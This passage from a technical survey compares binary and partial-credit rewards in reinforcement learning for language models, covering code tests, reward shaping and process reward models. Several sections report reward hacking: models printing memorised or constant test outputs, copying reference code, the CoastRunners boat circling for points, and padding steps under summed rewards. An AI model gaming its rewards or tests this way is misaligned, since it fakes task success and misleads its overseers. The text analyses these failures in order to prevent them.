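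However, the binary reward was unreliable. In the setting where it had the advantage, the policy learned both constraints in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest. Even runs with the same random seed had different results, because small differences in GPU arithmetic affect which outputs the policy samples. A designer who can do several runs may still prefer the binary reward, since failed runs are easy to spot and discard. A designer who can do only one may prefer a reward that reliably teaches one constraint.

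Under the graded reward, meeting the harder constraint always added 0.5, whether or not the output met the easier one, so an output that met only the easier constraint never earned the full reward. If the policy could learn each constraint separately, it would go on to learn the harder one. The stall must therefore come from how training proceeds, for instance because the policy concentrates on answers that meet the easier constraint and rarely tries any that meet the harder one.

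The theorem doesn't fully explain why starting probabilities had to be unequal. If both constraints start at 10% and are independent, exactly one holds in 18% of outputs and both hold in 1%. Half-right outputs are still far more common than perfect ones, yet partial credit worked in this kind of case. A plausible explanation is that the half-right outputs are split evenly between the two constraints, so training strengthens both. With starting probabilities of 50% and 1%, nearly all half-right outputs meet the same constraint.

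Unequal starting probabilities don't always cause a stall either. In their appendix, Shang and colleagues report pairs for which Qwen3-1.7B learned both constraints quickly under the graded reward, although it was much more likely to meet one than the other at the start. The binary reward also worked for some of these pairs but taught neither constraint for others, often because the policy almost never met both at the start. One of these pairs combined counting from 10 to 50 and printing only the multiples of 7 with starting the response with a verb, an easy constraint that also appears in a pair that stalls.

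Shang and colleagues chose the reported pairs to illustrate typical behaviours, so the experiments show that each outcome is possible but not how often it occurs. They also measured only whether the outputs met the constraints, so a policy could have succeeded with otherwise useless answers.

### When a half-right answer is a stepping stone

To cover outputs that share features, Shang and colleagues represent each output as a feature vector and measure the similarity of two outputs by the dot product of their vectors. If the vectors have length 1, an output's score grows at a rate equal to its own probability times its advantage, plus the sum of the same product for every other output, weighted by that output's similarity to the first.

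Even a slight similarity between outputs can matter. In the worked example, the perfect output contributes 0.0016 to its own score. If its similarity to the mediocre output is 0.1, the mediocre output adds 0.029, about 18 times as much. If the similarity is −0.1, the mediocre output subtracts 0.029 and the perfect output's score falls.

Negative similarity makes the stall worse. Shang and colleagues prove that, for some starting policies, the expected reward then never rises above the reward for the mediocre output, even though the policy could represent choosing the perfect output almost every time.

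Crediting a mediocre output can help the learner reach the perfect one when the two have positive similarity, meaning that training which raises one's score also raises the other's. The mediocre output provably causes no comparable delay when each push on it raises the perfect output's score by more than its own. If the two are similar enough, withholding credit from the mediocre output is a mistake, because training then lowers both scores. With true rewards of 1 for the perfect output and 0.8 for the mediocre one, and a mediocre output that starts at 50% probability, the expected true reward would then stay below 0.9 forever.

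In the hotel task, a model might search by date and distance but forget to filter by price. Its answer is half right, and rewarding this behaviour also strengthens most of what a perfect answer needs. Another model might always recommend the same hotel next to the station, which sometimes meets two requirements as well. A reward that counts requirements then gives both models the same score, even though rewarding the second model's habit does little to improve its searching and may lead it to search less.

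Some designers give partial credit for wrong answers that are likely to lead to the right one. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) uses a mathematics problem whose answer is 117 and gives a reward of 0.6 for 118, which a model reaches by doing the calculus correctly but overlooking an overlap at the origin. According to the paper, this graded reward, which also rewards intermediate steps, helps models that almost never succeed at the start. Reaching 118 takes most of the reasoning in the correct solution, but a model that habitually makes this mistake might still settle on it.

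*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) instead rewards the model for reaching intermediate results of a reference solution. It proves that this leaves the best policies unchanged, provided some policy reaches the goal almost surely. Learning can still stall under that guarantee, since the perfect output was already optimal in the worked example. Whether such credit avoids stalls depends on whether the intermediate results lie on the model's path to a solution.

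### Measuring success before choosing a reward

The right reward depends on the untrained policy, so a designer should first sample from it and record which requirements each output meets. The designer should also measure how often outputs meet all the requirements at once, because the separate success rates don't determine this. Two requirements with success rates of 50% and 10% are met together 5% of the time if they are independent, but perhaps never if they conflict. If the joint rate is far below the product of the separate rates, credit for the easier requirement may lead the policy away from a full solution. This is only a rough sign, because similarity in the theory refers to the model's internal features, which can't be read directly from its outputs.

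Rare successes require many samples. If each output has a 0.001 probability of full success, it takes about 3,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. An average success rate across prompts can also mislead, since 1% may mean that the policy occasionally solves each prompt or that it always solves one prompt in a hundred and never the others.

If the policy regularly meets all the requirements but one is much easier than the rest, a binary reward is worth trying first, preferably in several runs. If the policy initially meets each requirement at a similar rate, partial credit is less likely to stall training, and it helps when the policy rarely meets them all at once. If the policy almost never fully succeeds, it is better to start with partial credit. Shang and colleagues cite an experiment in which, in such a case, starting with partial credit and then switching to a binary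 reward worked better than using a binary reward throughout.

The designer should switch to a binary reward once full successes appear often enough to learn from, even if the graded reward is still rising. This requires tracking full successes separately from the graded reward during training. If the designer in the worked example waited until the policy produced the mediocre output 99% of the time, only one in 5,000 groups of 16 would contain a full success, and the other groups would be wasted.

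## Partial credit for passing some of the tests in programming tasks

In programming tasks, it is easy to start with partial credit and switch to a binary reward later, because both can be computed from one run of the tests. If a program passes 45 of 50 tests, its pass-rate reward is the share of tests passed, 0.9, and its binary reward is 0.

### Faster at first, no better in the end

Li and colleagues compared the two rewards on three language models, keeping everything else the same. They trained all three models with GRPO and also trained their main model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with RLOO. The 3,521 training problems came from LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset, two collections of contest-style problems, and the 403 test problems were newer ones from the same collections. Each run made 768 updates, with 64 problems per update and 16 programs per problem.

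The table shows the share of test problems that each trained model solved in one attempt (pass@1) and in at least one of 16 attempts (pass@16).

| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
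| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

With GRPO, the main model learned faster from pass rates at first, but this lead had almost vanished by the end of training. The early lead was weaker with RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies partial credit while full passes are rare.

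At pass@1, the binary reward does considerably better with Qwen3-4B, but the other differences are small. At pass@16, the pass-rate reward scored 1.7 to 2.3 points lower in all four comparisons. Two points are only about eight problems, and Li and colleagues report a single figure per setting without error margins. Still, the pass-rate reward's lower score in every comparison suggests that training on pass rates makes a policy's solutions slightly less varied.

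The two rewards also taught the main model to solve nearly the same problems. After training with GRPO, both versions of the model solved 2,650 of the training problems at least once, and neither solved 774. Only the version trained with the binary reward solved another 52, and only the version trained with the pass-rate reward solved another 45. If partial credit helped the model solve problems that are too hard for a binary reward, the pass-rate version should have clearly more problems that only it solved.

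Li and colleagues tried two variants on the main model. The first gave harder tests more weight, with difficulty estimated before training from programs written by three models. It reached 40.4% at pass@1 and 55.3% at pass@16. They based it on the reward used for the MiMo models, but the details of that reward are not public, so the result is only weak evidence about MiMo. The second variant used pass rates for the first 256 updates and the binary reward after that. It reached 40.6% and 57.8%, which avoided the loss at pass@16 but was practically the same as using the binary reward throughout.

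A test on a larger model gave similar results. In *Magistral* (2025), Mistral trained a 24-billion-parameter model for 250 steps with each reward. With the pass-rate reward, training discarded only a third as much data for lack of variation in the rewards, but the model finished 2% lower on LiveCodeBench and its answers lengthened more slowly.

### Where the updates point

Li and colleagues ruled out one reason pass rates could fail to help, which is that a program's tests tend to pass or fail together, making the reward almost binary. Among groups with any variation in reward, 77.5% had at least three different pass rates, and 47.2% of the programs in these groups scored strictly between 0 and 1.

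Li and colleagues then checked whether this richer signal leads towards correct programs. They took an early checkpoint from a pass-rate run and 392 problems on which none of the 16 sampled programs passed every test. A stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, supplied a correct solution to each problem. After one small GRPO update based on the group's pass rates, the probability of the correct solution had barely changed. When they added a rewritten version of the correct solution to the group, the probability rose noticeably under either reward.

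The rise is unsurprising because the group then contained text close to what was being measured. The near-zero change in groups without such text is more informative, but a binary reward would have produced exactly zero change in them. The probe can therefore explain why pass rates don't help in these groups, but not why they would do harm. It also tracks only one correct program per problem, and the update may have made other correct programs more likely.

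Li and colleagues also applied each program's update separately in 20 randomly chosen groups. In many groups, some programs raised the probability of the correct solution and others lowered it, so their effects largely cancelled. This resembles the similarity effect in Shang and colleagues' theory, where reinforcing one output can raise or lower the score of another.

### A slow program that passes 84% of the tests

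One of the problems is to write a program that replaces each number in a grid with the product of all the others, keeping only the remainder after division by 12345. For a grid containing 2, 3 and 4, the results are 12, 8 and 6. One sampled program multiplied all the numbers together and divided the product by each number in turn. This gives correct answers but is very slow on large grids. With 100,000 nine-digit numbers, the product has about 900,000 digits, and the program has to divide it 100,000 times. The program passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time.

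No small change makes this method fast. Division gives wrong results if the program keeps only remainders to keep the numbers short. For example, if the grid contains only 2 and 5 and the remainders are for division by 10, the product has remainder 0, and dividing that by 2 gives 0 instead of the correct 5. A fast program avoids division, for instance by taking the product of all entries before a given entry and the product of all entries after it, and multiplying their remainders.

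Another program in the same group passed fewer tests because of a logical error, but Li and colleagues consider it more useful than the slow program for reaching a correct solution. If the group's average pass rate lies between the two programs' pass rates, training makes the slow program more likely and the more useful one less likely.

To find out how common such conflicts are, they had DeepSeek-R1 compare every failed program with the correct solution. They counted a program as helpful if it was close to the correct solution and needed only a small fix, and as harmful if it used a different algorithm, relied on shortcuts or was too slow. Of the 392 problems, 318 had both kinds in the group. In 116 of these, the best-scoring harmful program passed more tests than the best-scoring helpful one. In 225 of the 392 problems, at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while a helpful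 one had a negative advantage.

The second count depends heavily on the language model that assigned the labels. With GPT-5.4 as the judge and the same instructions, it fell from 225 problems (57%) to 90 (23%). With DeepSeek-R1, it fell to 42% when the instructions omitted each program's pass rate. The share of problems in which a harmful program scored highest varied less, from 29% to 37% across eight combinations of judge and instructions.

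A score with no information about quality would rank the harmful program higher about half the time, if both kinds were equally common and ties were rare. By that standard, the pass rate gives some information about quality, but not much. The labels are also biased because they compare each program with a single correct solution, so a nearly finished program that uses another valid algorithm can count as harmful.

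### Giving the hard tests more weight

The difficulty weights that Li and colleagues tried stayed fixed during training. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced VeRPO, which recalculates the weights for every group of sampled programs. They had found that most tests are easy. In 53% of the problems from TACO, a collection of contest problems, the untrained Qwen3-8B passed more than nine tenths of the tests over 80% of the time.

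If a share ρ of the sampled programs passes a test, VeRPO gives the test a weight of roughly

exp(−2ρ) / (number of tests with a similar ρ).

The numerator gives more weight to tests that few programs pass. The denominator, a smooth count, keeps a large block of easy tests from dominating by sheer number.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that has 100 easy tests, which 95% of programs pass, and 10 hard ones, which 20% pass. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones. Program B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones.

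| Score | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Weights for difficulty only | 13.5 | 10.8 |
| VeRPO's weights | 0.13 | 0.41 |

Weighting by difficulty alone still puts A ahead, because there are ten times as many easy tests as difficult ones. VeRPO puts B ahead. Whether B deserves this depends on the problem. It fails half of the easy tests, which may mean that it handles difficult inputs but reads simple ones incorrectly, or that it is mostly wrong.

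Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average direction of training, so the excess influence of easy tests must come from the reward itself. Wang and colleagues instead describe the problem as easy tests inflating the baseline. Their weights correct the reward, so they can work even if this explanation is not quite right.

VeRPO adds the weighted score to a binary reward for passing every test. When Qwen3-8B had one attempt per problem, VeRPO's average pass@1 over six benchmarks was 1.26 points higher than that of ordinary GRPO with a binary reward. When the model could make up to four attempts and see test feedback in between, the average gain was 3.12 points. The largest gain was 8.83 points, on problems from the contest site Codeforces. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-4B, VeRPO gained 3.53 points on average.

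Partial credit accounts for only part of these gains, because VeRPO also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation and favours solutions that need fewer attempts. The table shows the effects separately on Codeforces, with several attempts allowed.

| Training reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Binary, ordinary GRPO | 31.6% |
| Binary, with VeRPO's other changes | 34.7% |
| Raw pass rate alone | 29.4% |
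| VeRPO's weighted score alone | 37.6% |
| VeRPO's weighted score plus binary | 40.4% |

About 3 points of the 8.8-point gain came without partial credit, and the weighted score added the other 5.8. Wang and colleagues also combined the binary reward with the raw pass rate in one version, and with a score that weighted tests only by difficulty in another. Those versions solved between 35.1% and 35.8% of the problems, hardly more than the version without partial credit. Most of the benefit therefore depended on how VeRPO weighted the tests.

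### Tests that already pass

Weighting matters even more when a model repairs existing software, because most of the tests check functions that already work. Suppose a project has 98 such tests and 2 tests for the reported bug. An empty patch passes 98% of all the tests. A patch that fixes the bug but breaks three of the 98 working tests passes 97%, so it gets a lower pass-rate reward than the empty patch.

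In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained agents for this kind of repair, using the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B as the base. When the reward was the raw pass rate, performance collapsed early, and they stopped evaluating that run at step 50. Their method, CodeLift, treats tests with identical results across the group's patches as one test. It then weights each resulting test by how many distinct kinds of patch fail it, so a test that every patch passes has no weight.

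CodeLift solved 38.3% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt, compared with 34.6% for the binary reward. On the Python part of SWE-bench Pro, which requires more complex repairs, the figures were 20.2% and 16.5%. The method also gives credit to useful intermediate edits, so the weighting may not account for the whole gain.

Xu and colleagues also adapted VeRPO's weights to this setting. The trained model scored 34.5% on SWE-bench Verified, no better than with the binary reward, but 19.5% on SWE-bench Pro, three points better.

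### When the model hardly ever writes a working program

In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) worked with the 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder, which almost never passes all the tests. They gave partial credit for reaching several stages that come before passing a first test.

| What the program does | Functional score |
|---|---|
| Has a syntax error | 0 |
| Has valid syntax | 0.2 |
| Runs without crashing | 0.4 |
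| Prints anything | 0.6 |
| Passes some or all tests | 0.6 + 0.4 × pass rate |

The full reward was 60% functional score and 40% security score, with the security score coming from a tool that scans code for unsafe patterns. Sijwali and Saha trained the model on example solutions and then used PPO. They tested each version on 20 prompts. The share of programs with valid syntax was 45% before PPO and 60% for the best PPO version. One of the 20 programs from that best version passed at least one test, while no program from the other versions did.

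These differences amount to three more valid programs and one passed prompt. Two other PPO versions did worse than the model before PPO, with 15% and 25% valid syntax. The best version continued from an earlier PPO checkpoint, so its extra training may have helped too. Sijwali and Saha list a comparison of binary and partial rewards as future work.

The reported average reward for the best version, 0.41, is also too low. With 60% valid syntax and perfect security scores, it should be at least 0.47. The evaluation may have used a stricter functional score than the one in the table.

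*Scheduled Partial-Credit RL for Reliable Code Generation with Small Language Models (WIP)* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, used 100 prompts and included a binary reward. PPO with the binary reward made the model worse. When training used partial credit from the start, 27% of programs had valid syntax. When it used the binary reward first and partial credit afterwards, 63% of programs had valid syntax and 9% passed at least one test.

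This schedule reverses the order that Li and colleagues tried, and its success is hard to explain because a model that hardly ever passes learns little from a binary reward. If the second phase was added to a full first phase, some of the improvement may come from longer training. The results also concern valid syntax and single passed tests, and neither study shows that the trained model completely solves more problems.

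Rewarding programs merely for running can hurt performance. *Agnostics* (2025) describes training Qwen3-4B to write programs in Lua, with a reward of 0.2 for a program that finished without an error but printed the wrong output. The reward earned from these partial scores grew faster than the reward from full solutions. The model's responses often introduced a "draft" program that ignored the problem and printed fixed text such as "0". The models trained this way scored lower than the comparison model on both Lua test sets.

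The SecureCodeRL scale gives the same trivial program 0.6. If half of a model's serious attempts have syntax errors, its serious attempts average at most 0.5 even if all the others pass every test, so the model would get a higher functional score by always printing "0". The small studies don't report whether this happened, and high rates of valid syntax alone can't rule it out.

### Why DeepCoder's developers refused partial credit

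In 2025, Luo, Tan and colleagues released DeepCoder-14B, a 14-billion-parameter programming model trained with a strict binary reward. According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepCoder-14B*, a program earned 1 only if it passed every test in a sample of tests. For problems with many tests, the team sampled the 15 with the most complex inputs. The team rejected partial rewards because they could lead to reward hacking. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, the strict reward was meant to prevent the model from printing memorised answers to public tests, or from handling simple edge cases without solving the main problem.

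Both tricks earn something under a pass-rate reward. If 3 of 15 tests are public, a program that prints their answers earns 0.2, but it would earn nothing under the binary reward. According to Agentica's *DeepCoder 14B Preview*, the model's score on LiveCodeBench rose from 53% to 60.6% after training with the binary reward. So a binary reward can work for a model that already solves many problems, but this result doesn't show that partial credit would have worked less well.

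*X-Coder* (2026) inspected 700 outputs from a model trained on pass rates and found shortcuts in 60 of them. In 56 cases the program contained the sample inputs and outputs from the problem statement, and in the other 4 it printed a constant or made some other empty guess. The shortcuts didn't inflate the test results, since 59 of the 60 programs failed every hidden test. It's unclear whether partial credit caused the shortcuts, because there was no model trained on a binary reward for comparison.

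### Mistakes in the tests

Strict rewards depend more than partial credit on the tests being correct. *X-Coder* reports an error rate of 5.27% per test for its training data. If errors were independent, 56% of suites with 15 tests would contain at least one wrong test. A correct program would receive 0 on such a suite under the binary reward, but usually more than 0.9 under the pass-rate reward. An error that lowers the reward of every program in a group by the same amount also cancels out under the pass-rate reward. Real errors probably cluster in certain problems, which would leave more suites without errors.

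DeepCoder's developers, Luo and colleagues, had seen flawed and missing tests destabilise earlier runs, so before training they kept only problems whose official solution passes every test. The Decoder's *DeepCoder 14B matches OpenAI's o3-mini performance with a smaller footprint* adds that each problem needed at least five tests. The official solution can reveal a wrong test but not a missing one, so a program that is wrong only on untested inputs earns full reward under both rules.

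### What could explain the disagreement

The table lines up the comparisons with a binary reward. The benchmarks differ, so the sizes of the changes are only roughly comparable.

| Model | Partial credit | Change in pass@1 against binary |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Raw pass rate | −2.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B | VeRPO | +3.5 points |
| Two 7B models | Raw pass rate | −0.2 to +0.3 points |
| Qwen3-8B | VeRPO | +1.3 to +3.1 points |
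| 24B Mistral model | Raw pass rate | −2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Raw pass rate | Training collapsed |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | CodeLift | +3.6 to +3.7 points |

Model size explains little of the difference in results, because Qwen3-4B appears both where partial credit helped and where it didn't. The way the reward counts tests fits the results better. The raw pass rate never clearly beat the binary reward by the end of training, and all the clear gains came from methods that reduce the influence of easy tests. But the researchers who reported these gains were testing their own methods, which also changed other parts of training.

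A model's starting success rate probably matters more than its size. Li and colleagues' main model solved about 77% of the training problems at least once by the end of training with either reward, so the binary reward had successes to reinforce on most problems. The 1.3-billion-parameter model had almost no successes. Models also learned faster early in training when rewarded for pass rates, which fits this explanation because full passes are rarest at the start.

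Models that rarely succeed have the most need for partial credit, but they are also the most likely to learn to exploit its flaws. *Kevin* (2025) trained a model to write programs for graphics processors. The first attempt used a 7-billion-parameter model, which often copied the reference implementation it was supposed to improve. According to the paper, these copies were probably the only outputs with a positive reward, and normalising the advantages then reinforced them disproportionately. The 32-billion-parameter model that replaced it still needed stricter checks to stop it from leaving the hard part of the work to existing code.

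Test quality can't easily explain the difference between Li's and Wang's results. Problems in LeetCodeDataset have 100 tests on average, and those in Wang's training set have 104. Wang and colleagues found the same surplus of easy tests in two other collections, so this surplus is probably common in contest problems. Test quality helps explain why raw pass rates did so badly in software repair, where an unchanged project already passes most of its tests.

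Training length could explain part of the disagreement. In Li's experiment, the advantage of partial credit faded over a run that sampled about 786,000 programs. VeRPO's lead on Codeforces appeared around step 80, when training had sampled only about 26,000 runs of up to four attempts each, and it then grew. That lead might still fade in a longer run, but the binary reward's results had already levelled off while VeRPO's were rising, which makes that less likely.

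Binary rewards may become less practical as tasks grow. In *Zero2Repo* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole software projects, a submission can fail after passing 387 of 388 tests. One compromise is to give partial credit but reserve a large part of the reward for a full pass. *Let Execution Do the Teaching* (2026) describes a reward of 1 for a full pass and otherwise 0.6 times the pass rate, with negative scores for programs that fail to compile or that break other rules. A program that passes 99% of its tests earns 0.59.

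With GRPO, this compromise has no effect in groups where every program runs and none passes all the tests. Multiplying all their rewards by 0.6 leaves the advantages unchanged, so a slow program that passes 84% of the tests has the same advantage as before. With RLOO, its advantage would shrink by 40%. To change which of the failed programs training favours, the designer has to change how the tests count towards the reward.

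## Partial credit paid at each step

A model that writes a program receives partial credit only once per program, because the tests run after the whole program is written. A robot or a game-playing agent can earn rewards during an attempt, and if it can return to where it earned one, it may be able to earn it again.

### A loop that is worth more than the finish

Suppose an agent earns 1 for finishing a race and 0.2 each time it passes a checkpoint. By turning round, it can pass the checkpoint every four steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward *k* steps away counts for 0.99ᵏ of its size. Measured from the first pass, endless circling is worth

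0.2 + 0.2 × 0.99⁴ + 0.2 × 0.99⁸ + … = 0.2 / (1 − 0.99⁴) ≈ 5.1.

Finishing is worth at most 1, so the best policy under this reward never finishes. A time limit would have to be very short to change that, because six passes take only 20 steps and are already worth 1.09. Reducing the checkpoint reward doesn't help much either, because circling beats finishing whenever that reward is more than 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 0.04.

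Rewarding only the first pass through a checkpoint removes the loop but can still encourage detours. If the finish is 20 steps away and a side trip to a checkpoint adds 10 more, the trip lowers the value of finishing from 0.82 to 0.74. A checkpoint reward of 0.2 easily outweighs that loss.

### The bicycle and the boat

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first, according to their account as quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. The agent earned a reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty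 on the other half.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a better-known case. The boat-racing game CoastRunners awards points for hitting targets along the course but does not directly reward progress towards the finish. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

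DeepMind (2020) later described the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from finishing the race to going in circles. Reward shaping means adding rewards for progress so that an agent learns a task faster. The description fits the intended goal, but the reward for the targets was the game's own score, which OpenAI had assumed would reflect finishing. Penalizing the bicycle agent for riding away from the goal would have removed its incentive to circle. The boat agent also needed a reward for finishing.

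### Paying for changes in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that cannot create such loops. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which says roughly how promising the state is. Each step then earns, on top of the ordinary reward,

γ × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state).

If the potential in the race is 0.2 at the checkpoint and 0 everywhere else, reaching the checkpoint gives a reward of 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198. Leaving it one step later gives −0.2, which is −0.198 after discounting, so the lap's net reward is zero.

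The same cancellation happens for any potential and any route. Over *n* steps from state *s*₀ to state *s*ₙ, the discounted payments are

(γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)) + γ(γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)) + … + γⁿ⁻¹(γΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*ₙ₋₁)).

The potential of every state in between appears twice, once as a payment and once as a charge of the same discounted size. The sum therefore telescopes to

γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀).

The second term is the same whatever the agent does from *s*₀, so it can't affect which policy is best. If the run never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero.

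A single lap can still earn a positive shaping reward. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, an agent that starts 10 metres away and returns to the same spot after four steps gains 10 × (1 − 0.99⁴) = 0.39. But with a potential of 0 at the goal, every run from that spot eventually collects a total of 10 from the shaping, so the lap only gives the agent part of that total earlier.

Subgoals can also determine the potential. Klassen describes a grid on which an agent must collect four flags in order and then reach a goal. The state records how many flags the agent has, and each flag raises the potential by a fifth of the estimated number of steps from start to goal. Returning to a collected flag's location doesn't raise the count, so the agent can't earn the reward for that flag twice.

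Ng and colleagues also prove that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make the best policy worse in some task. A different bonus may be harmless in a particular task, but the designer would have to know enough about that task to be sure.

The guarantee requires the designer to apply the whole formula, including the penalties for lost progress, and to use the same discount factor as the learner. If the designer leaves the discount factor out of the formula in the race example, reaching the checkpoint adds 0.2 and leaving it subtracts 0.198 after the learner's discounting. Each lap then gains 0.002, and endless circling is worth about 0.05. This is harmless when finishing earns 1, but with a potential of 20 at the checkpoint, the same mistake would bring back the full 5.1.

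Klassen lists two more conditions for tasks without discounting (γ = 1). The task must have an end state that the agent cannot leave and that gives no further reward, and every policy must eventually reach that state.

### Where the episode ends

Many training runs stop at a goal or a time limit, and then the term γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) doesn't vanish. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) uses an example with two final states to show the harm this can do. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, entering the first earns 1,000γ and entering the second earns 100 + 10γ. The shaped reward is therefore higher for the wrong final state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

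Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever a run stops, including at a state where a time limit interrupts the agent. The same state can keep its usual potential when a run passes through it. Paying no shaping reward on the last step doesn't solve the problem, because the sum then ends with the potential of the second-to-last state, which also depends on what the agent did.

With this rule, the agent loses all its credit for progress at the last step. Suppose the potential is the share of a route covered, there is no discounting, and a robot has covered 60% of the route when time runs out. The robot gained 0.6 along the way and loses 0.6 at the end. Potential-based shaping therefore doesn't suit a designer who thinks a half-finished job is worth something. That value belongs in the ordinary reward, where the number chosen has all the consequences described in earlier sections.

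### What the theorem does not promise

The theorem covers which policy is best once training is over, but not how soon training finds it. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains any speed-up in Q-learning. A learner that gets potential-based rewards makes exactly the same updates as one that doesn't but starts with the potentials added to its estimates of future reward. Under the usual rules for choosing actions, the two also behave identically.

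A potential is thus a first guess at the value of each state, and a bad guess can slow learning down. If the starting estimates are too low, the time a learner needs just to find the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the task. Starting too high is safer, because in tasks without randomness the time then grows only polynomially. The ideal potential is the true value of each state under the best policy, but a designer who knew these values would have little need for training. Klassen describes an approximation for a grid on which each step gives a reward of -1 and moves succeed 80% of the time. It sets the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

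Policy-gradient methods may gain even less. If such a method credits each action with all the reward that follows it, the shaping adds −Φ(*s*) to that credit, where *s* is the state in which the agent acted. This amount doesn't depend on the action, so it acts as a baseline and can at most reduce noise. GRPO and RLOO lose even that benefit when they compare total rewards for answers to the same prompt. Without discounting, the shaping adds the same −Φ(*s*₀) to every answer's total, which cancels out in the comparison, so a group in which every answer fails still gives no learning signal.

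The theorem also holds whether or not the original reward reflects the intended goal. If the boat agent's reward is the game score, circling in the lagoon scores higher than any normal way of completing the course, and adding potential-based rewards would preserve that ranking.

### Adding up scores for lines of code

A language model that writes a long solution also moves through a series of states, each consisting of the prompt and the text so far. A process reward model is trained to score each step of a solution. Its scores can give the policy feedback long before the final answer, but most of them measure how good a step is, not how much better or worse it makes the solution. If the scores are added up, the policy can therefore earn more reward by adding steps, as the bicycle agent did by riding extra circles.

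In *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a process reward model for programs. They labelled a partial program +1 if at least one of 20 sampled continuations passed all the tests, and −1 otherwise. The model predicted this label after each line. The policy earned 1 for passing all the tests, plus the line scores, weighted by 0.25 if the program failed and 0.025 if it passed.

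Suppose the predictions are perfect and the reward adds them up. A ten-line program that goes wrong only in its last line earns 0.25 × (9 − 1) = 2, while a correct program of the same length earns 1 + 0.025 × 10 = 1.25. Every harmless line before the mistake adds 0.25. To prevent this, Dai and colleagues divided the line scores by the number of lines, which changes the two rewards to 0.2 and 1.025.

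A policy could still gain by writing comments, which are much easier to write than correct code. Ten comments before the mistake would raise the failed program's average line score from 0.8 to 0.9. Dai and colleagues labelled comments 0, which they say removes the incentive. But their formula still counts comments as lines, so adding them now raises the average of programs with more bad lines than good. A program with two good lines and eight bad ones averages −0.6, and ten comments raise this to −0.3.

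They also used the process reward model to initialize PPO's value network, which predicts future reward. The table shows the share of LiveCodeBench problems that Qwen2.5-7B and Doubao-Lite, a ByteDance model of similar size, solved in one attempt.

| Use of the line scores | Qwen2.5-7B | Doubao-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 28.2% |
| Paid as rewards | 28.5% | 28.9% |
| Starting point for the value network | 29.6% | 28.2% |
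| Both | 30.1% | 29.8% |

Rewarding individual lines raised accuracy by about one percentage point, or six of the 612 problems, which is too little to mean much without repeated runs. For Qwen2.5-7B, initializing the value network from the line scores helped more, and a policy can't exploit this by writing extra lines. Wiewiora's result makes it a natural alternative to rewarding progress, although his proof covers Q-learning and not PPO. Combining the two methods gave the best results on this benchmark for both models.

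The process reward model's training data mattered more than how the policy's training used the model. The Doubao-Lite result of 29.8% comes from a process reward model trained only on programs that failed but began correctly. When Dai and colleagues trained it on all the programs they had collected, the policy solved 26.9% of problems, fewer than it did without line scores.

### Crediting the weakest step

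Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, attribute much of the reward hacking with process reward models to summing the step rewards. Their example is a wrong solution to a problem about rotating a complex number. The first three steps are only thinking about the problem, and the other six are an attempt to solve it. In the table, the summed credit for a step is its own score plus the scores of all later steps, before any baseline is subtracted.

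| Step | Score | Summed credit | Weakest-step credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

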